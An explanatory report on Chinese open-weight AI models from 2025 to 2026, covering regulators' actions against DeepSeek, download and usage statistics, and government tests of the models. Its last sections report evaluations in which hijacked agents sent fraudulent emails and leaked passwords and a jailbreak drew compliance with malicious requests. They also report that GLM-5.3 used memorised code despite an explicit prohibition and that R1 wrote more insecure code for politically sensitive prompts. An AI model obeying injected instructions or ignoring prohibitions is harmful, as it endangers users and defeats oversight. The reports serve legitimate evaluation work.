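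The regulator believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service anywhere, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Beijing responded by urging "relevant countries" not to politicise technology. In April the regulator announced that when DeepSeek launched in Korea, it had sent users' personal information, including their prompts, to several companies in China and the United States without consent (Reuters, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, 2025). DeepSeek had by then stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate that received them, and the regulator told DeepSeek to have the earlier ones destroyed. The app returned to Korean stores on April 28, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

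Italy and South Korea objected to much the same conduct within three weeks of each other. DeepSeek denied that Italian regulators had authority over it, but changed its practices for the Korean ones. It had more to gain by cooperating in South Korea, where the regulator presented the suspension as temporary and made clear which changes would end it.

### Germany asks Apple and Google to decide

On May 6, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the EU only if the destination country protects the data to a European standard or the company adds safeguards that do. The EU has not recognized China as meeting that standard. Kamp's office concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data were protected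 in China, since Chinese authorities have wide access to company records and German users could not enforce their rights there.

DeepSeek did not comply, and it has no office in the EU where a regulator could easily enforce a fine. On June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) therefore reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice promptly, and it risks liability if it leaves up something whose illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis. Apple and Google had to consider the notice but did not have to remove the app.

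Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises this use of the law because it asks app stores to judge complex privacy disputes. Apple might also remove an app in one EU country because of a non-binding notice, while the same app stays legal in a neighbouring country. The objection has force here because the legal question is technical. Under European regulators' joint guidance, a person who types data directly into a foreign company's service has not made a "transfer" in the legal sense, but the company makes one if it passes the data to a separate processor abroad. Berlin's complaint concerned DeepSeek's use of Chinese processors, which an app reviewer at Apple cannot easily check.

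### The Czech warning

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, issued its warning on July 10, the day after the government barred DeepSeek's products from state administration. A warning under the Czech Cyber Security Act requires operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems to rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and respond accordingly, but it does not itself ban anything.

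NÚKIB gave the most detailed reasons of any authority. It cited a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to report newly found security flaws to the industry ministry within two days and bars them from disclosing the flaws to foreigners. The ministry passes the reports to the security service, which could use a flaw before anyone fixes it. NÚKIB also noted that analysts had found an unprotected DeepSeek database on the open internet containing more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and secret keys.

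Its warning covers DeepSeek's API as well as the app and website. A Czech office might use a Western program without knowing that it sends each request to DeepSeek's servers. The warning also affects developers who built on DeepSeek's own service, whom a ban on the app alone would miss.

The table sets out the measures in date order. None of them prohibited the public from downloading the weights.

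| Date (2025) | Place | Legal ground | Reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Italy | Data protection | DeepSeek's processing of data from people in Italy, through app or website | No end date; investigation opened with the order |
| January 31 | Taiwan | Information security rules for the state | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | No end date |
| January 31 to February 11 | Texas, New York, Virginia | Governors' orders | State devices; in Virginia also state networks | Open-ended |
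| February 4 | Australia | Protective security direction | Federal government systems and devices | Still listed in 2026 |
| February 15 | South Korea | Data protection | New downloads of the app | Ended April 28, 2025 |
| June 27 | Germany (Berlin) | Data protection, through a notice under platform law | App store listings | Left to Apple and Google |
| July 10 | Czech Republic | Cybersecurity law | App, website and API on important systems; isolated local models exempt | In effect since publication, with no end date |

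### The same model on American servers

Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud and to GitHub on January 29, the day before the Italian order. Amazon offered it a day later. DeepSeek received neither the customers' data nor any payment for their requests. In March, Amazon launched a version that customers could use without renting their own machines, and charged $5.40 per million output tokens, about two and a half times DeepSeek's price.

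Microsoft treated the model and the app as separate products. In May its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that Microsoft did not allow its employees to use the DeepSeek app, because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in the answers. He defended offering R1 on Azure by saying that anyone could run the open model on their own servers. He also said Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful side effects, but did not explain the changes in detail.

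On February 18, the American search company Perplexity released the weights of R1 1776, a modified version of R1 named after the year of American independence. The original R1 avoided questions on subjects that Beijing censors, or gave official Chinese answers, no matter who ran it. To change this, Perplexity had specialists list about 300 such subjects, used the list to pick out 40,000 relevant prompts in several languages, collected factual answers to them, and trained R1 further on these examples. It then tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions and confirmed that its mathematics and reasoning had not suffered.

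R1 1776 showed that an outside company could change a Chinese model's behaviour without DeepSeek's help, within a month of R1's release. But Perplexity could correct only the behaviour it knew to look for, and researchers later found that a smaller version of R1 1776 again gave answers in line with Beijing's positions after they compressed it.

### What the bans missed

R1's weights mattered more to developers than the app did, because they could use the weights in their own products. The 2025 bans barely restricted this use. Throughout the year, a private company in Milan or Sydney could run R1 on its own machines or rent it from Microsoft, and could sell software built on it.

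Whether this was a failure, as critics say, depends on what each authority was trying to prevent. The Italian, Korean and Berlin regulators enforce privacy law, and a copy of R1 on an American server sends no personal data to DeepSeek. Their measures addressed the conduct they objected to, at least where DeepSeek complied. NÚKIB was also consistent. It described how DeepSeek's products refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings and repeat the Communist Party's line on Taiwan, but expressly excluded this censorship from the grounds for its warning. A local copy without retraining would censor in the same way, so exempting local models would have made little sense if censorship had been one of the agency's reasons.

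The exemptions are harder to apply than they look. NÚKIB's covers models whose "entire source code" is publicly available and open to analysis, and Victoria's has a similar condition. This suits ordinary software, whose instructions a reviewer can read line by line. DeepSeek published R1's weights and the code to run it, but not its training data or full training code, and nobody can tell what R1 will do by reading its 671 billion weights. R1 fails the condition on a strict reading, while a loose reading would exempt any model with published weights, however little else its developer has disclosed.

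Neither exemption deals clearly with cloud hosting. An agency in Melbourne that uses R1 through Azure does not meet Victoria's requirement to run it on a government system, but Microsoft supplies the service, not DeepSeek. Victoria's ban extends to products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which may or may not include weights that Microsoft copied from a public website. Officials wrote these rules when they were thinking mainly about an app on employees' phones.

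The federal government later tried to close this gap for its own agencies. A July 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) that agencies will have trouble finding these products.

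## August 2025 to mid-2026: Chinese models become the most downloaded

While governments were restricting DeepSeek's products in the summer of 2025, Chinese language models overtook American ones in total downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change to late July. In March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. A year later, Chinese models had 1.15 billion and American models had 723 million.

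Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write about open models at Interconnects AI, tracked downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face. They left out image generators and the small programs that turn text into numbers for search engines, and assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. For the period up to July 2025, they used Hugging Face's records and removed abnormal spikes. Since then, their own software has recorded every model's download total each day.

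### How Alibaba's Qwen displaced Meta's Llama

Europe led in downloads in 2023 because of the French company Mistral AI, and Meta took the lead in 2024 with Llama 3. Lambert and Brand trace the next change to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Qwen's growth sped up while Llama's levelled off.

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. Over the next six months, Qwen gained 617 million and Llama 152 million. Developers starting new projects were also moving away from Llama. In August 2024, 44% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Meta's models. By February 2026, Meta's share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%.

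The other leading Chinese developers have far fewer downloads than Alibaba because they publish mainly large models, which few people can run. By May 2026, DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million, compared with 108 million for an Alibaba Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Zhipu and MiniMax have even fewer downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 47% of downloads.

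### Why download counts mislead

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program made it. Software teams often have a server that downloads a model again each time it tests a change to their product. A team that runs 100 tests a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, even if it uses the model for nothing else, while a company that downloads DeepSeek-R1 once and serves a million customers from its own copies adds one download.

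Automated traffic favours small models, which are quick to download, and old ones, which programmers wrote into their test software years ago. In the first seven months of 2026, one small model for comparing sentences had 1.55 billion downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. So across the whole site, automated traffic mostly inflates the counts of models older than the Chinese surge, but among recent language models it inflates Qwen's, because Qwen offers more popular small models than any other developer.

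Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove this traffic from Hugging Face's complete records for June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models of every kind and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, which would cut the testing team's 3,000 downloads to 30. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, partly because the tests for a tool called vLLM automatically load a small, little-used model that Meta published in 2022.

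On this stricter measure, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. It was the first time China had passed the United States in this data.

The House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models gave a much higher figure, putting the Chinese share at 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The number probably comes from Hugging Face (2026), which published the same share in its spring review. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, and the American share was 36.5%. If the committees used Hugging Face's figure, their "preceding year" ended nine months before their report came out.

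The 41% and 17.1% figures probably differ mainly because the two sources treat models without a country differently. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 57.6% of downloads are of models from individuals and online groups with no national base, many of whom repackage companies' models. Excluding those downloads, China's share is about 40%, close to the committees' 41%. The 41% is therefore best understood as a share of the downloads that can be assigned to a country.

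Company figures need the most caution. In August 2026, Alibaba said Qwen had passed three billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this claim and compared it with Hugging Face's 2026 totals of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a month with a major release, and six months at that rate would come to less than one billion. Alibaba's figure may include other sites or more kinds of model. Alibaba leads Meta on every count, but the thirteenfold lead implied by the article comes from comparing numbers from different sources.

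### Derivatives, tokens and spending

A derivative is better evidence of use than a download, because someone has altered the model and published the result. Researchers find derivatives through a label in which the uploader names the base model. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies that only change the file format. By this count, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The count misses models that companies fine-tune privately and those whose uploaders leave the label blank.

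Derivative totals also vary with the counting rules. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. That implies about 58,000 for Meta. The companies' own counts are well above these. Meta claimed more than 85,000 for Llama alone at the end of 2024, and Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen.

Tokens measure how much text a model processes. The most widely used public data on token use comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models through a single API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found substantial use of open-weight models. Much of the traffic was for coding, but an unexpectedly large amount was for creative role-play, so OpenRouter's customers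 are probably not typical of business users.

Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's token counts for the ten most used open models of each month. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had most of the traffic in mid-2025, and by January it shared the lead with the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means no Llama model was in the top ten, though people may still have been using several. Longpre and colleagues argue that OpenRouter's data overstates the use of models that have no API elsewhere, since customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can easily buy from those companies directly.

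Counting the models named in scientific papers avoids both problems, because downloads by test servers don't affect the count. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among papers using a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, appeared in 0.7% of papers. Scientists have more reason than most companies to want weights they can examine and alter, so the result can't be generalized to business use, but it independently confirms the Chinese lead.

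Spending, by contrast, goes mostly to closed models. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Open models had the other 20% or so of usage but only 4% of revenue, so they brought in about a sixth as much per token as closed models.

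Even that 4% went first to inference providers, and a company that runs a free model on its own computers adds nothing to it. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much software would need changing if a government banned Chinese models, though it is a fair measure of which AI companies earn money.

| Measure | Chinese share | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | Cumulative to March 2026 | Automated downloads |
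| Downloads on the whole site (Hugging Face) | 41% | Year to February 2026 | Unclear treatment of models with no country |
| Filtered downloads of new models (Longpre and colleagues) | 17.1% | Year to August 2025 | Repackaged Chinese models count as stateless |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | February 2026 | Private fine-tuning is invisible |
| Tokens on the ten most used open models (Lambert and Brand) | 72.7% | January 2026 | One service, with unusual customers |
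| Open-weight models in single-family papers (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% | Published August 2026 | Scientists only |

### Why developers chose Chinese models

Developers who want a small model have more Chinese ones to choose from. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, and Qwen 3 alone ranges from 0.6 billion weights, which a phone can hold, to 235 billion. A developer can test an idea with a small Qwen on a laptop and move to a larger one without rewriting much software. Small models matter because most people have modest hardware. Longpre and colleagues found that half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, although the average size of a downloaded model had risen to 20.8 billion.

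Licences also helped. Alibaba published most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets companies change and sell the software with almost no conditions. Llama came with Meta's own, more restrictive licence, which companies' lawyers had to review. Some newer Chinese licences are stricter.

Chinese developers also release more often, and interest in a model fades fast. Hugging Face estimated that active interest lasts about six weeks on average, and observed that developers who stop releasing models soon lose users to those who continue. DeepSeek followed V3 with R1 and then V3.2 within a year. Other companies released more models after R1's success. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025, while Tencent and ByteDance each increased their releases eight- or ninefold.

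People chose among the larger models by quality. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, DeepSeek-V3 put China ahead of the United States among open models in December 2024. China's lead in quality has been smaller than its lead in adoption. Lambert and Brand's explanation is that people usually pick the best open model available, so a slight advantage in quality can win most of the users.

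The USCC describes a loop in which wide use gives developers what they need to improve the next version, which attracts more users. Derivatives add to this because other developers can build on them. According to The AI Wire, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American companies released in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

### The price of a billion tokens

Suppose a company's customer-service software generates one billion output tokens a month, or roughly 750 million words. At April 2026 list prices, this would cost $25,000 a month with Anthropic's leading model ($25 per million output tokens), $30,000 with OpenAI's ($30), and $3,480 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro ($3.48). It would cost $600 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at the $0.60 that the American provider Fireworks listed when the model came out in August 2025.

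These bills leave out input tokens, which providers charge for separately at lower rates. They are also calculated as if each model used the same number of output tokens for the same job. If V4-Pro needed twice as many as Anthropic's model, its bill would be $6,960, still less than a third of Anthropic's. If its answers were worse, paying an engineer to check them could cost more than the difference between the two bills.

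The American open model, gpt-oss-120b, is the cheapest of the four by a wide margin, so price alone cannot explain why developers choose Chinese models. V4-Pro is much newer and larger, and it can do harder work. Chinese labs won users mostly through the combination of price and ability.

People download American open models when a competitive one is available. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, which are larger, stayed below the benchmark for their size.

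Open models are cheap partly because inference providers compete with one another. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to DeepSeek's models, so a provider that charges much more than its costs will lose customers. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the price of Claude because only it and its licensed hosts can sell access. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue compare the market for open models to a commodity market, where the buyer pays for computing power and gets the software almost free.

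*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduced a working paper in which two economists asked why customers were not making more use of open models. Using OpenRouter data for May to September 2025, they calculated that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, soon closed much of the gap, and cost 87% less to run. They then identified customers paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. They estimated that moving this demand to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved about $25 billion across the whole market in 2025.

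The $25 billion is the least certain of these numbers because it assumes that all AI customers resemble those on OpenRouter, who can switch models by changing a line of code. A bank that has tested and approved one model cannot switch so easily. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty and lack of information may keep customers with their current models. Some customers may avoid the cheaper model because it is Chinese. The calculation counts the extra money they spend as waste, though they may think it worth paying for lower legal and security risk.

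OpenRouter's customers have since moved far in the direction the paper recommended. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Their share had been about 20% a year earlier.

### The ranking in late 2026

In mid-October 2026 the strongest open-weight models were still Chinese. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 18. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that until that month, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one.

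This changed when Meta returned to open-weight models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). At the time of the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). On October 15, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on Apple's most powerful desktop computer (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

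Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American open model by a clear margin and estimated that the gap with the best Chinese models had roughly halved. This fits the ranking that the House committees cited in November, which placed the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Download counts will take longer to show whether developers are coming back to Meta, because products already built on Qwen keep downloading it.

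The best closed models remain ahead of every open one, though the size of the lead varies by test and month. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The investor Tomasz Tunguz charted the best open and closed models on Arena and found that they stayed close for nearly a year after R1, until closed models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 pulled away in 2026.

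The lag may be shorter in hacking skills. The chairmen of the two House committees wrote that assuming a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" there. They cited a Zhipu model that an American developer judged, in September 2026, to match a closed American model from five months earlier, a gap slightly shorter than the average.

### Why Chinese firms publish their weights

Training a leading model is expensive, and publishing its weights lets competitors sell access to it. American officials and many outside researchers give different explanations for why Chinese companies publish their weights anyway.

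The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see a state strategy behind the low prices of Chinese models. Their report cites an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers would find it hard to leave. The committees add that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and can continue because of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. In the committees' view, the low prices are meant to make customers dependent, and Beijing will later exploit that dependence by raising prices or restricting access.

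The commercial explanation is that Chinese companies are short of chips and many foreign customers won't send them data, so they cannot easily sell a hosted service abroad. If they publish the weights, foreign providers can run the model instead, as American clouds did with R1. The developer gets a reputation, and sometimes a paying customer, as Moonshot did with Cursor. Alibaba has a further reason to publish weights because it rents out cloud computers. Rai reported that it distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa.

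The shortage of chips also shaped the models. The researcher Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee in April 2026 that American laboratories work on efficiency too, but that Chinese ones make it central to their research largely because they have to. Moonshot, for example, trained one version of Kimi K2 to work with weights rounded to four bits so that it would need less memory. These savings also help customers with modest hardware, which makes the models more attractive to publish and download.

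Losing money on an open model is not by itself evidence of state involvement. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to build an economic model in which companies choose how open to make their AI models and developers then choose which ones to build on. They estimated that, for companies releasing open models in general, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost, and that companies accept the loss mainly for longer-term reasons. American companies have similar motives. AMD and Nvidia, for example, each published more than 200 models in 2026, partly to show off their chips.

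Baidu and MiniMax had preferred closed models until DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Chinese companies came to treat openness as part of their long-term competitive strategy instead of a short-term tactic. The timing is consistent both with firms copying a successful rival and with firms responding to official encouragement, which grew in the same period.

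The computer scientist Yoav Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that outsiders cannot measure how much the companies depend on the state. China publishes little about its subsidies, and the line between private and state enterprise is blurred.

The two explanations can both be true, because Beijing can encourage something that companies already want to do. The State Council's instruction shows that the government wants Chinese models used abroad, but not that officials told Alibaba or DeepSeek to publish any particular one. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that mainly wanted the power to cut customers off would prefer them to use a hosted service.

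Stricter licences cannot settle the argument, because a company that wants revenue and a state that wants leverage would both tighten terms once they had enough users. A better test is a case where the two interests conflict, such as an order from Beijing to withhold a model that its developer wants to publish. If the developer obeyed, that would show that the state can control future releases, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing earlier ones.

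## September 2025 to November 2026: what tests of Chinese models found

The American government began publishing tests of Chinese models soon after those models took the lead in downloads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and by November 2026 it had tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

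Warnings about Chinese models often combine four separate risks. The developer could receive the user's data, the model's answers could follow Beijing's political line, the model could write insecure code or obey an attacker, or someone could have planted a hidden behaviour in it during training. Running the model on one's own machines removes only the first risk, because the other three come from the weights themselves.

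### CAISI's evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models first. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, compared R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some its own. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

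The evaluation also found that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. The day before, DeepSeek had released a successor to V3.1 and cut its API prices by more than half, which probably reversed that result.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and judged it a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored below GPT-5, a closed American model, on seven of the eight, and above gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, also on seven. A developer who wanted the strongest available weights therefore had good reason to choose Kimi.

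CAISI later began to express the gap in months. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks across many benchmarks, then finds the American model with the same ability and compares release dates. By this method, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released that June, was about six months behind in general ability, roughly level with a model from December 2025, and about four months behind in hacking, roughly level with one from February 2026.

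CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of benchmark. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on high-school mathematics competitions, whose questions are public. But on an unpublished CAISI test that requires rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen, so the private test is the better guide to how the model will handle new work.

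### How quickly hacking skills reach open models

The later tests focused on hacking, and most used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The tester gives the model a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and the model has to write the most powerful attack program it can. The tester then runs the program and counts how many of 16 capabilities the attack achieves, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

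Three government bodies have used the benchmark on Chinese models. CAISI has used it both alone and with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, ran its own tests, which 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes in detail.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score by tester |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | CAISI 21.4%; UK AISI and CAISI 24%; Japan 21.0% |
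| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | UK AISI and CAISI 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | CAISI 38.1%; Japan 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | CAISI 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | CAISI 57.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | CAISI about 61%, best of three attempts; Japan 52.1%, one attempt |

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some months later, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download, scored about as well. The comparison is rough because CAISI kept the best of GLM-5.3's three attempts at each task. Zhipu's own figure is lower, at about 54%. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu also pooled three runs of each task.

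The Japanese institute almost missed the ability. In its first run GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, well below its predecessor. According to the logs, in 32 of the 41 tasks the model never called the tool that runs and grades its work. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and the same weights scored nearly fourteen times as much. A low score on a test like this may only mean that the tester set the model up badly.

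High scores also call for caution. The flaws are public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, and the institute tested V8 alone, without the other protections that surround it in a real browser. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a separate test by the security company Irregular, which hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used memorised code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

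Tests on whole networks are harder to pass from memory. UK AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

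UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. Its estimate came before GLM-5.3. The five-month lag behind Mythos Preview that the House committees cited comes from Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), published by Anthropic. That delay was short but did some good, as organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during it.

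### Data sent to China

CAISI did not test whether Chinese developers collect data. For GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it compared, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that the developers' own services might give different results. The evidence that data goes to China concerns DeepSeek's app and API, and comes from the privacy regulators who acted against the app in 2025.

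Running the weights on a machine cut off from the internet removes this risk. A hosted service from any country carries a version of it, because the operator's government may be able to demand a copy of what customers send. Countries differ in how far their laws limit such demands.

### Political bias in answers

The evidence of political bias is strong. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the American models also repeated some.

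Kimi K2 Thinking's political bias varied with the language of the question. CAISI gave models a set of questions and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that each answer agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% in Chinese, level with the most censored DeepSeek model, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish company's customers would therefore see much less of the bias than a Chinese-speaking user in Singapore.

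Academic researchers have found similar results. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

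Running the model locally does not remove this bias, since CAISI found it in weights running on its own servers. Retraining can reduce it, as it did in Perplexity's R1 1776. The bias matters more in a tool that summarises news or helps pupils with history homework than in a hotel-booking assistant, whose users will seldom ask about Taiwan's status.

This is the only test finding that is clearly specific to Chinese models. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold official values, and developers train their models accordingly. Models from other countries have political leanings too, but no comparable law requires American developers to make their models express particular views.

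### Insecure code and hijacked agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out a task. An attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in something it will read, like a calendar invitation. In CAISI's first evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when the tester used a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training.

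A company that hosts R1-0528 itself is still vulnerable to hijacking, because the attack arrives in the company's own email. But not all Chinese models are this vulnerable. Nine months later, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models it tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking seems to depend mostly on how much work a developer has put into it.

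In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained some politically sensitive details, even though they had no bearing on the programming. For *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*, it gave the full-size model 50 programming tasks, with 121 variations of irrelevant details such as where the customer was based. It ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model in the study. R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it.

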